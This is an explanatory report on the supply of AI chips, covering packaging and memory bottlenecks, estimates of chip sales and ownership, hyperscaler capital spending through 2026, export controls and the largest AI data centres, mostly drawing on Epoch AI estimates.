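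Packaging does not need EUV machines, so TSMC could expand it sooner. It still took two years to raise CoWoS capacity about fivefold, from 13,000–16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to 65,000–75,000 at the end of 2025. These are outside estimates, as TSMC does not publish the figures. Expanding one step also helps only if the others keep up, since a packaging line cannot finish AI chips without memory.

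### Which step limited output

In 2023 and 2024, packaging was the main limit on the supply of AI chips. Mark Liu, then TSMC's chairman, said in September 2023 that customers were short of CoWoS packaging capacity rather than processor dies, and that TSMC would need about 18 months to catch up. His estimate was about right. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), whose estimates begin in 2024, finds that packaging was especially tight in late 2024 and early 2025. Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD (Nvidia's main competitor in GPUs) were then using nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output.

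In March 2026, Epoch AI calculated that over the whole of 2025 the same four companies used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS capacity and HBM by value, but only about 12% of advanced processor dies. It concluded that packaging and memory, not processor dies, had limited production that year.

The high shares are weak evidence of a shortage on their own. Hardly anyone except AI chip designers buys HBM or CoWoS packaging, so these companies would use most of the supply even in a glut. Their low share of advanced processor dies is more informative. Most of those dies go into phones, computers and networking equipment, so AI chip designers could get more by outbidding other customers. They could not get more HBM or CoWoS packaging this way because there were almost no other buyers to outbid.

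In Epoch AI's later quarterly figures, the four companies' share of packaging fell to 80–85% as TSMC expanded, while HBM became scarcer. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025, partly because new US export controls had closed the Chinese market. Samsung alone had shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to China in December 2024, just before the controls took effect. But American demand absorbed the freed-up supply within months. Nvidia's B300, introduced in mid-2025, carries 288 gigabytes of HBM, 3.6 times as much as the original H100.

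The four designers' spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory made up 63% of component costs by the end of 2025, up from 52% at the start of 2024.

Designers can pay much more for memory if they have to. Epoch AI gives the usual price of HBM as $10 to $20 per gigabyte, so the HBM in a B300 costs roughly $2,900 to $5,800, while Nvidia sells the chip for an estimated $38,000 to $49,000. A designer that cannot get the memory loses the whole sale, which explains why major customers have reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, and even for the EUV machines to equip them.

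By late 2025 the shortage had spread well beyond AI. The same companies make memory for phones, cars and game consoles, and prices rose in all of those industries. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) quotes a senior Micron executive calling it "the most significant disconnect between demand and supply" in 25 years in the business. All three HBM makers have effectively sold out. The International Energy Agency, which follows chip supply because it affects how fast data centres' electricity use can grow, expects the HBM shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

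Supply has tightened again at other production steps in 2026. In August, Parekh described packaging as the new bottleneck, and Intel is promoting its own packaging method as an alternative to CoWoS. In November, Nvidia announced agreements to support more substrate production at Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics. Its commitments to suppliers have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, which secures components for Nvidia but may leave fewer for its competitors. Processor dies could also become harder to get, because Rubin uses TSMC's newer 3-nanometre process and AI will take a larger share of that capacity.

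### How many chips there are

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI works backwards from their revenue. For Nvidia, it takes the revenue from AI computing in each quarter, divides it among chip models according to what executives have told investors, and then divides by an estimated price:

chips sold ≈ computing revenue × the model's share of it / average revenue per chip

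Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's Hopper generation of chips, mainly the H100 and H200, brought in about $126 billion up to October 2025, excluding the versions for China. At around $30,000 a chip, that is 4.2 million chips. The full model, in which prices vary by year, gives 4.3 million. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, disclosed sales of 4 million for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. For the next generation, Blackwell, the model gives 2.54 million chips, about 15% below the 3 million that Huang disclosed.

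The estimates for other companies are based on less evidence. Google buys its TPUs through Broadcom, a chip company that does part of the design work and orders the chips from TSMC. Epoch AI therefore starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates the price of a TPU from the cost of components and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Amazon, Epoch AI relies mainly on a single disclosure about Trainium2, and for Huawei, on analysts' reports.

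The uncertainty ranges differ accordingly. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 681,000 H100s and H200s in the last quarter of 2024, with a 90% range of 580,000 to 797,000. For Google's TPU v5e, the estimate is 301,000, with a range of 184,000 to 443,000.

Converting chips to H100-equivalents adds a different kind of uncertainty, because it compares them by their peak speed at arithmetic on 8-bit numbers, while the speed of a running model also depends on memory and on the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in one year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. The growth rate of "AI compute" therefore depends on what the chips are used for.

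### Growth and ownership

The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Since 2024 it has grown about 2.5-fold a year, doubling about every nine months.

Much of the growth in 2023 came from one new product, Nvidia's H100. According to Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia sold about 174,000 AI chips in the last quarter of 2022 and 466,000 in the last quarter of 2023, 2.7 times as many. Their combined compute rose more, by a factor of 5.8, because the H100 had almost completely replaced the A100 and has about three times its peak speed. Better chips therefore contributed nearly as much to the growth as higher sales did. A switch to a new chip on that scale does not happen every year, so it is not surprising that growth slowed in 2024.

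Growth may have slowed further since then, but the change is not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before the launch of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales, according to Shilov. Google's supply is also growing quickly. Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with computing power equal to that of 2 million H100s and double that of the previous quarter's shipments.

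Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had bought a total of about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, roughly three times as many as a year earlier. Fewer were in operation, since a delivered chip can take weeks or months to install. About 16 million were running if the delay is one quarter, and about 12 million if it is two.

The five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Google had about a quarter of the world total and Meta about a tenth. The rise in the five companies' share may be somewhat exaggerated because the data exclude Google's TPUs from before 2023, which would have made up more of its stock in early 2024 than at the end of 2025.

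Ownership and use of AI chips differ because many AI developers rent them. OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation. Anthropic probably had at least 1 million. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. The rest ran recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and many other kinds of AI. But the leading developers' demand is growing faster than supply, and the hourly price of renting a GPU rose by about 30% in early 2026, although rental prices normally fall as chips age.

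Purchases from Nvidia have grown faster among other buyers than among hyperscalers. In its latest quarter, AI cloud companies, industrial firms and other businesses accounted for $47.5 billion of its data-centre revenue, nearly three times as much as a year earlier. Hyperscalers accounted for the other $60.1 billion, or 56% of the total. The reported growth rates imply that their share was about 69% a year earlier. But these sales exclude the chips that hyperscalers design themselves, so hyperscalers' share of all compute may not have fallen.

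### Why hyperscalers design their own chips

Nvidia's gross margin is about 75%, so it charges roughly four times what its products cost to make. A hyperscaler that designs its own chip avoids much of this markup, but must pay for the design work and often for a partner such as Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, Google's TPU v6e cost about $4,400 per H100-equivalent and Amazon's Trainium2 about $5,900, compared with $25,000 for an H100.

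The real saving is smaller, because the H100 dates from 2022, two years before the other chips shipped in quantity, and the comparison leaves out the costs of design, software, servers and networking. Developers may also reach less of an unfamiliar chip's peak speed.

A company with its own chip can tailor it to its work, has another source when Nvidia cannot deliver, and can bargain with Nvidia. SemiAnalysis, a chip industry research firm, argues that customers benefit from adopting TPUs "even before turning one on", because Nvidia has to compete for their orders.

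Google has reduced its dependence on Nvidia the most. It held more compute than any other company at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to its TPUs. Anthropic has ordered at least 1 million TPUs from Google, and Meta has also placed an order. Amazon probably shipped more than 2 million Trainium2 chips in 2024 and 2025, many of them for Anthropic, but it still buys heavily from Nvidia. Microsoft and Meta produce far fewer chips of their own. Oracle designs none and buys from Nvidia and AMD, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Google’s TPU Business Outpaces Rivals as Hyperscalers Accelerate Custom AI Silicon Strategies*.

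Sales of custom chips sped up in 2026. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips and networking reached $16.7 billion in the quarter it reported in September, up 221% from a year earlier, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027*. That is less than a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion over nearly the same months, though the gap in compute is smaller because TPUs cost less for the compute they provide. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* reports that Broadcom had begun shipping OpenAI's first chip. It also reports that Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, considers the newest TPU at least comparable to Nvidia's Rubin, but Broadcom sells the TPU, so his claim needs independent testing.

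Nvidia still accounted for more than 66% of the AI compute in use at the end of 2025. Many developers have written their software for CUDA, its programming system, and would have to adapt it for other chips. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models on its platform in May 2026. Many developers had trained at least one model on Nvidia chips, while few outside Google had used TPUs. The sample covers only models that the public can download, and many developers do not disclose their hardware. (Nvidia has since agreed to buy Hugging Face.)

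Companies that design their own chips face the same manufacturing limits, because TSMC also makes TPUs and Trainium chips, which need the same packaging and memory as Nvidia's.

### Export controls and Huawei

The US government banned the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which complied with the limits until the government tightened them a year later. Its next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the H100's peak speed, but the government restricted that too in April 2025. While Nvidia could export them, chips for China made up around 15% of its AI chip sales. Nvidia estimated that the H20 restrictions reduced its revenue by about $8.0 billion in a single quarter.

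The US government relaxed the rules later in 2025 and now licenses some exports of the H200. Under a January 2026 rule, exporters must show that these sales do not reduce supply to American customers. In its forecasts, Nvidia still assumes no revenue from selling data-centre computing hardware to China.

About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The Chinese total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the compute in the country.

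Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips in other countries without importing them. A US rule has restricted this since 19 November 2026. Data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies need licences for advanced AI chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. It is too early to tell how much rented capacity Chinese developers will lose.

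The main Chinese alternative is Huawei's Ascend series. US controls cut Huawei off from TSMC and restrict China's access to EUV machines and foreign HBM, so Huawei depends on a separate manufacturing chain with less advanced equipment. According to Epoch AI, an Ascend 910B has about 35% of an H100's peak speed, and the later 910C has about 77%. Huawei shipped the equivalent of roughly 45,000 H100s in each of the first three quarters of 2024, while Nvidia's quarterly sales of H100s and H200s rose from 551,000 to 791,000. Ascend chips made up about 6% of the AI chips sold worldwide in 2025, and Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest. Hugging Face found only one well-known developer, Zhipu AI, that had documented training a model on Ascend chips, although press reports say that DeepSeek and others have done so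 too.

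## From 2024: the rise in capital spending

Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta was nearly flat in 2023, then grew by more than 60% in each of the next two years. Their plans for 2026 imply even faster growth. The table shows their capital spending by calendar year, in billions of dollars. The figures include purchases of property and equipment plus assets obtained through finance leases, so the totals for 2022 and 2023 are slightly higher than cash purchases alone.

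| Company | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 67 | 53.7 | 83.9 | 134.7 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 31.5 | 32.3 | 52.5 | 91.5 | 195–205 |
| Microsoft | 28.4 | 41.2 | 75.6 | 118 | 170 |
| Meta | 31 | 28.1 | 39.2 | 72.2 | 135–145 |
| Total | 158 | 155 | 251 | 416 | 720–740 |
| Growth | | −2% | 62% | 66% | 73–78% |

Nearly all of these figures come from Charles Fitzgerald, who writes the Platformonomics blog. Those for 2022 and 2023 are based on *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2024), those for 2024 on *Follow the CAPEX* (Platformonomics, 2025), and the plans on *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The 2022 entries for Amazon and Microsoft are calculated from the growth he reports for 2023. Meta's 2022 entry includes only cash purchases.

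The companies' own figures for 2025 agree with the table when the same definitions are used. Microsoft's cash purchases were $83.1 billion, according to Compare the Cloud's *Oracle leads hyperscaler CapEx surge with 431% infrastructure spend growth since 2022*. Adding its $29 billion of finance leases gives $112 billion, and the remaining $6 billion in the table's figure is probably equipment it had received but not yet paid for. Amazon's own total is $128 billion, according to D'Innocenzio's *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* (2026). This is lower than the table's figure because Amazon subtracts incentives and the proceeds of sales, and leaves out finance leases. Alphabet's figure is the same on both measures.

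Microsoft moved first, raising its capex by 45% in 2023 while Alphabet's rose by 2%. Fitzgerald estimated that roughly $9 billion of Microsoft's capex that year, or 22%, was for AI, because capex had jumped by about four percentage points as a share of revenue after holding at 13–14% for years. Capex at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, fell by 10% in 2023, to $24.8 billion, before rising to $53.3 billion in 2024 and $96.5 billion in 2025. Even companies experienced in building data centres needed more than a year to turn a decision to spend into actual spending.

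In the third quarter of 2026 the four companies spent $210 billion, more than in the whole of 2023 and 84% more than a year earlier. Capital spending had already reached 44% of revenue at Meta and 39% at Microsoft in 2025, according to Platformonomics. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) found that capital spending at a wider group of 20 cloud and internet companies rose from under 9% of revenue in 2021 to over 16% in the first half of 2025. Synergy considered this level comfortable because telephone companies typically spend 16–18%, but the largest spenders were already far above that range. The four companies and Oracle accounted for 13% of all capital spending by S&P 500 companies in 2020 and 30% in 2025. Analysts expect their share to reach 52% by 2028, according to S&P Global (2026).

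### How the plans for 2026 moved

Companies usually forecast the year's capex for investors and update the forecast with each quarter's results. Fitzgerald's record of the 2026 forecasts, in billions of dollars, shows that most of the increase came by July.

| Company | January | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 220 | 220 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 195–205 | 195–205 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 130–145 | 135–145 |
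| Microsoft | 140 or more (estimate) | 175 | 170 |
| Total | 640 or more | 720–745 | 720–740 |

Alphabet and Meta had also raised their forecasts in the spring, to $180–190 billion and $125–145 billion, according to FactSet (2026). Microsoft's January figure is Fitzgerald's estimate, because the company was not giving a calendar-year forecast at the time. The apparent increase of $35 billion by July is therefore partly a correction of that estimate.

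The total also mixes definitions, because each company forecasts capex on its own measure.

Microsoft made the only cut, of $5 billion, and blamed late deliveries of capacity from other companies. It rents some data-centre capacity through finance leases, so a late handover moves the spending into a later period. Late deliveries probably also explain much of the shortfall in its third quarter, when it spent $45.2 billion after forecasting more than $50 billion (Bishop, 2026, *Microsoft Azure revenue surges 48% to $33.2B, beating expectations*). Microsoft said that finance leases had made up a smaller part of its spending than before. The lower spending seems to reflect a shortage of finished capacity, and gives little reason to think that Microsoft wants less of it.

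The four companies had spent just over $515 billion by the end of September. Their plans leave $205–225 billion for the fourth quarter, about the same as in the third, but some companies would have to increase their spending while others reduced theirs.

| Company | Third quarter of 2026 | Implied fourth quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7 billion | about $45 billion |
| Alphabet | $51.4 billion | $63–73 billion |
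| Microsoft | $45.2 billion | more than $50 billion |
| Meta | $34.9 billion | $49–59 billion |

*Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) gives the same range for Alphabet. *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026) reports Microsoft's figure, which is the company's own forecast. Meta's figure is its planned spending minus the $85.8 billion it had already spent.

Subtracting the other three companies' spending from the nine-month total leaves roughly $177 billion for Amazon, which means $43 billion of its plan is unspent. Its cash-flow figures give a similar answer. Amazon (2026) reported operating cash flow of $168.3 billion and a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the 12 months to September, so its capital spending was $210.7 billion, net of proceeds from sales and incentives. If $35–40 billion of that fell in the last quarter of 2025, $44–49 billion of the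 plan remains.

A drop of that size seems unlikely. Some of the third-quarter surge may have been temporary, because Amazon's spending outside AWS jumped from about $11 billion to $28 billion. But AWS alone spent $51.1 billion that quarter, more than the plan now leaves for the whole company. Amazon will probably exceed its forecast, as it did in 2024, when it told investors in October to expect $75 billion and spent $83.9 billion by the end of the year.

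### Epoch AI's trend

Epoch AI estimates that capex has grown by 72% a year since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, doubling about every 15 months. The estimate uses quarterly totals for five companies, the same four and Oracle, from the second quarter of 2023 to the last quarter of 2025. Epoch AI fitted a straight line to the logarithm of these totals, because constant percentage growth forms a straight line on a logarithmic scale. The 90% confidence interval of 66% to 78% reflects how far individual quarters strayed from that line and doesn't measure how likely the growth is to continue.

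If the trend continues through 2026, capital spending will reach $770 billion, according to Epoch AI. This figure is not directly comparable with the $720–740 billion that the four companies plan to spend, because Epoch AI includes Oracle, counts new finance leases at every company, and projects from past spending rather than company plans.

Epoch AI describes the five companies' spending in 2025 as "nearly half a trillion dollars", but Voronoi's *Big Tech AI Spending Over Time* gives $448 billion for the same five. Voronoi's figure is very likely more exact, because growth of 72% from $448 billion gives $770 billion. On that figure, adding Oracle raises the 2025 total by only about $30 billion.

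The trend has held up well so far. Epoch AI had projected $155.1 billion for the first quarter of 2026, and the actual figure was $156.1 billion, according to *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Fitzgerald's growth rates imply that the four companies spent roughly $130 billion in that quarter. If the gap of about $25 billion between the two counts lasts all year, the five companies will spend more than $800 billion on Epoch AI's measure. In the third quarter, the four companies spent $210 billion without Oracle, more than the roughly $203 billion that the trend implies for all five.

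### What the money buys

Alphabet gives the clearest breakdown of its capital spending. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65% of its investment in technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment and 35% to data centres. Technical infrastructure made up the "vast majority" of its $51.4 billion of capex, so it spent at most about $33 billion on servers and networking equipment and $18 billion on data centres. Alphabet expects the servers and networking equipment to last six years and the parts of its data centres between seven and 40 years.

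The split is probably typical. Goldman Sachs' *Tracking Trillions* models AI investment across the whole industry and allots $494 billion (65% of the total) to computing hardware in 2026, $232 billion (30%) to data centres and $39 billion (5%) to power. In Epoch AI's cost estimate for a single large site, hardware accounts for 68%.

A growing share of Microsoft's capital spending goes to short-lived equipment, mainly processors. The share was about three quarters in the third quarter of 2026, compared with about two thirds in the preceding three quarters and half in the third quarter of 2025, according to 财联社's *微软，业绩全面超预期* (2026). Processors begin to earn money soon after delivery if a building is ready for them. Some of the increase may reflect higher prices rather than more computing, because Microsoft said that memory and storage had become more expensive.

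If the four companies split their planned 2026 capex in Alphabet's ratio, roughly $475 billion would go to servers and networking and $255 billion to buildings. These are upper limits for data centres, since about a third of Amazon's capex in the third quarter was outside AWS, and not all the data centres serve AI. The credit research firm CreditSights estimated that about 75% of hyperscalers' capex in 2026 would go to AI infrastructure, according to Silicon Canals. That would be about $550 billion for the four companies, but no company publishes the figures needed to check the estimate.

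### Why the companies keep spending more

Executives mainly argue that building too many data centres wastes money, but building too few is more dangerous because a company may lose its customers to a rival for good. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in July 2024 that "the risk of underinvesting is dramatically greater than the risk of overinvesting". All four companies made some version of this argument in that round of quarterly results, according to Platformonomics (2024).

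A simple calculation shows how much this asymmetry matters. Suppose that extra capacity would waste an amount C if demand fell short, and that not having it would cost L if demand arrived. With a probability p that demand arrives, building is worthwhile when

p × L > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + L)

If a shortage would do five times as much damage as a surplus, the company should build whenever it thinks the chance of needing the capacity is more than one in six. The weak point of this argument is the ratio, which nobody outside the company can measure and which changes as budgets grow. Pichai made his remark in a year when the four companies spent $251 billion, well below the cash their businesses generated. They now plan to spend almost three times as much, and in the third quarter of 2026 only Microsoft had positive free cash flow.

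Executives also say the demand already exists. Amazon and Microsoft told investors in mid-2024 that they were short of AI capacity. In October 2026 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that Amazon was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds and that customers were taking the capacity almost as fast. He expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028. He argues that customers who use AI on AWS buy more ordinary computing and storage, so returns on AI chips alone understate what the investment earns. Jassy conceded that spreading the cost over 25 years might be more convenient, but said the opportunity would not last that long.

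Meta has no comparable cloud business, and its case for spending depends more on future costs. Its personal agent, Muse, needs a lot of computing. Meta expects to make Muse more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year, and says the agent will then be profitable once its revenue has grown.

Spending that makes sense for each company can still add up to too much investment overall. Suppose two companies, A and B, compete for AI profits of 100, before the cost of capacity. Moderate capacity costs 10 and heavy capacity costs 40. If both build the same amount, they share the profits equally, but if one builds heavily and the other moderately, the heavy builder takes 90. Each cell shows A's profit after the cost of capacity, then B's.

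| | B builds moderately | B builds heavily |
|---|---|---|
| A builds moderately | 40, 40 | 0, 50 |
| A builds heavily | 50, 0 | 10, 10 |

A earns 10 more by building heavily, whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore build heavily and earn 10 each, rather than the 40 they would have earned if both had held back. They cannot easily agree to build less, because competition law generally forbids rivals from limiting capacity together.

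Larry Swedroe, a financial consultant, made this argument about the actual companies in an article that CFO Dive summarised, drawing on a paper by Kai Wu of the investment firm Sparkline Capital. Swedroe thought the companies would do best if they coordinated and invested moderately, but that each one's fear of being left behind could destroy profits for all of them, even if the technology succeeded. Customers might still benefit, because excess capacity tends to lower prices.

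The conclusion assumes that total profits are fixed. If heavy building by both companies made new products possible and raised the total from 100 to 180, each would earn 50, more than if both had held back. Both come out ahead by building heavily once the total passes 160. The disagreement over AI capex is largely about whether new capacity creates enough new business or mostly divides up existing business. Full data centres are evidence of unmet demand at today's prices, but weaker evidence of demand for the capacity that companies are ordering now, some of which will not open for years.

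### The record of forecasts

Analysts underestimated spending in both 2024 and 2025. At the start of each year, the average Wall Street estimate implied growth of roughly 20%, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Actual growth exceeded 50% both times.

The same happened with forecasts for 2026. The consensus was $465 billion in the autumn of 2025 and $527 billion that December, and the four companies' plans are now about 40% above the December figure. Goldman Sachs does not name the companies it counts, but its total for the third quarter of 2025, $106 billion, is close to the $112.5 billion that CFO Dive counted for these four. A separate December forecast, in IEEE ComSoc's *Hyperscaler capex > $600 bn in 2026* (2025), was just over $600 billion for the four companies and Oracle. Goldman's own analysts came closer than either forecast.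 They thought spending could exceed the consensus by as much as $200 billion, reaching $727 billion, if it followed earlier technology booms.

The companies underestimated their own spending too. Early in 2025, Amazon forecast about $105 billion for the year, Alphabet $75 billion and Meta $60–65 billion. By their own measures, Amazon spent $128 billion, Alphabet $91.5 billion and Meta $72.2 billion. Amazon and Alphabet each exceeded their forecasts by about 22%, and Meta spent 11% more than the top of its range. Early in 2025, Microsoft also told investors that its capital spending would grow more slowly in the fiscal year starting that July, but it soon reversed that forecast.

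These errors are connected. FactSet finds that analysts' estimates stay close to what the companies announce and rise when the companies raise their plans. A consensus of many analysts therefore contains far fewer independent judgements than there are analysts. Epoch AI's trend, which does not use company forecasts, has so far been more accurate for 2026.

Spending more than expected doesn't always buy more computing than expected, because part of the extra money goes to higher memory prices. Some forecasts have also been too high, including Meta's for 2023 and Microsoft's for the third quarter of 2026.

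### Chinese companies and the outlook for 2027

The four largest Chinese spenders, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, invest far less than the American companies. The research firm TrendForce expects these four, the four American companies and Oracle to spend a combined $957 billion in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. Subtracting the four American companies' planned spending leaves about $230 billion for Oracle and the four Chinese companies.

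That remainder is very rough. The same subtraction for 2025 leaves less than $50 billion for all five, which is too little when Oracle alone accounts for about $30 billion. TrendForce evidently counts the American companies' spending more narrowly than Fitzgerald does.

In February 2025 Alibaba promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it later said it would spend more. By comparison, Amazon spent about $55 billion in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Capital spending understates the computing that Chinese companies use, because some of them rent capacity abroad.

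None of the four American companies had given a figure for 2027 by the end of October 2026, but Amazon expected to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expected a significant increase. Alphabet had signed commitments to buy $924 billion of equipment, capacity and energy in future years. The main forecasts differ partly because they include different companies.

| Forecast | Companies | Capex in 2027 |
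|---|---|---|
| Fitzgerald | Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | about $1 trillion |
| Epoch AI's trend | the same four and Oracle | about $1.3 trillion |
| TrendForce | the same five and four Chinese companies | over $1.5 trillion |
| Analysts' consensus | hyperscalers, not named | about $1.1 trillion |

The figure in the second row assumes that Epoch AI's growth rate continues for another year. Epoch AI gives no figure more precise than "over $1 trillion". The consensus figure, $777 billion for the same group in 2026, comes from Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*.

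Even if the four companies spent $1 trillion in 2027, growth would be only 35–39%, the slowest since 2023. The consensus implies growth of about 42%, then almost none up to 2030. TrendForce expects 60%, up from its earlier forecast of 50%. Goldman Sachs thinks the 2027 consensus is probably too low, and the revisions so far support that view. Analysts' estimate of Alphabet's 2027 capex has risen from $82 billion to $301 billion, according to iTiger's *The AI Spending Boom is Outrunning Wall Street Estimates*, and their estimate for Meta has risen by 162%. To spend that much, both companies would have to keep securing enough chips, buildings and cash.

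## From mid-2024: the largest data centres and what is being built

The first data centre on the current scale was Colossus, which Elon Musk's company xAI built in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* reports that xAI began converting a former Electrolux factory in April 2024. By 2 September the site had 100,000 H100s and 139 megawatts (MW) of IT power. xAI's *Our gigafactory of compute* reports that construction took 122 days, against a forecast of 24 months. Reusing a building saved time. Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers* explains that mobile generators also saved time, because the local grid could not supply enough power.

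xAI says it doubled the site to 200,000 chips in another 92 days. Epoch AI dates that capacity to February 2025, more than five months after the first 100,000, perhaps because it counts chips in use rather than chips delivered. The site, now called Colossus 1, has since grown to 340 MW. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it.

Training is the main reason to put so many chips in one place. In a common method, each group of chips holds a copy of the model and works through a different part of the data. After each step, the groups must combine their corrections to the model before starting the next, so that all copies stay identical. If a model has a trillion adjustable numbers and each correction takes two bytes, each copy has two terabytes to share at every step, which would take 16 seconds over a connection carrying one terabit a second. Inside a data centre, thousands of short connections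 carry this traffic in parallel and finish far sooner. Inference doesn't require so many chips in one place, because a small group can answer a request on its own.

Several sites can share a training run, so that no single location has to supply all the power. Their owner can lay more fibre between them or let each site take many training steps before combining results. The second method reduces traffic between sites but may make training less effective. Epoch AI considers such arrangements uncommon so far and says companies have demonstrated them only below the largest scale. Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026* describes linked Google campuses around Omaha and Columbus, and Measured AI's *Meta's Prometheus and Google's Central Ohio AI Cluster* reports that Meta plans a training network spanning more than one region.

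### The largest sites

The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled about every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. The record for IT power has doubled every ten months, according to its *AI data centers*. Computing capacity has therefore grown 3.3-fold a year and power 2.3-fold, so the largest sites have gained about 40% more computing per watt each year, mainly because of newer chips.

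| Date | Largest site by compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon, New Carlisle, Indiana | 300,000 |
| October 2025 | Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 370,000 |
| March 2026 | Amazon, New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2, Memphis | 1.1 million |

The compute trend is based on only ten record-setting observations. When Epoch AI randomly varied their capacities and dates within the likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. Two of the ten observations were for Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, which Epoch AI credited with 760,000 H100-equivalents in May 2026. Epoch AI's October estimate was 536,000, so the table omits Prometheus. The trend holds without Prometheus because Colossus 2 has grown so much.

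xAI began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, next to an existing building. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that the first 110,000 GB200 processors were running by October, less than eight months later, and that the site reached 946 MW in June 2026. It still had that capacity in September. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, shares the site with Anthropic and the maker of the coding tool Cursor.

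In November, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's New Carlisle site first, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2 is first again in Epoch AI's newest list, with 1,246 MW and nearly 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Growth from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to nearly 1.5 million still matches a doubling every seven months.

### How outsiders measure a data centre

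Owners seldom publish a site's capacity, so Epoch AI estimates it. According to its *Methodology*, researchers find sites through announcements, news reports and satellite images. They distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse by the combination of outdoor cooling equipment, a row of backup generators and a substation. Images from different months show when the owner cleared the land, finished the roof and installed the cooling. Local permits often give the number of planned buildings and the size of the generators.

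Cooling equipment reveals a site's power because nearly all the electricity that computers use turns into heat. The basic formula is:

IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of a cooling unit from its type and visible features, using the specifications of hundreds of products. At a Google building in Omaha, for example, it counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres wide, and estimated a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. A permit for the building listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

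If the owner has disclosed its chips, Epoch AI can use a more reliable formula:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

The last factor, 1.14, accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers. SpaceX said in the filing for its share offering that the first part of Colossus 2 had 110,000 processors and about 210 MW of "compute power". Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to cover the servers alone, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power.

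To convert power into compute, Epoch AI also needs to know which chips a site uses. If the owner has not said, Epoch assumes the site uses the chips the company was buying about one quarter earlier.

About 80% of the IT power estimates should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For New Carlisle, that means anything from 740 to 1,450 MW, so small differences in the ranking mean little. Mistaking one kind of cooling for another can cause a larger error. Epoch AI at first calculated 1.5 GW for Microsoft's Fairwater building in Wisconsin because it had treated air-cooled condensers as cooling towers. The cooling model doesn't work on Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious cooling equipment outside, so the estimate for New Carlisle has to come from other evidence.

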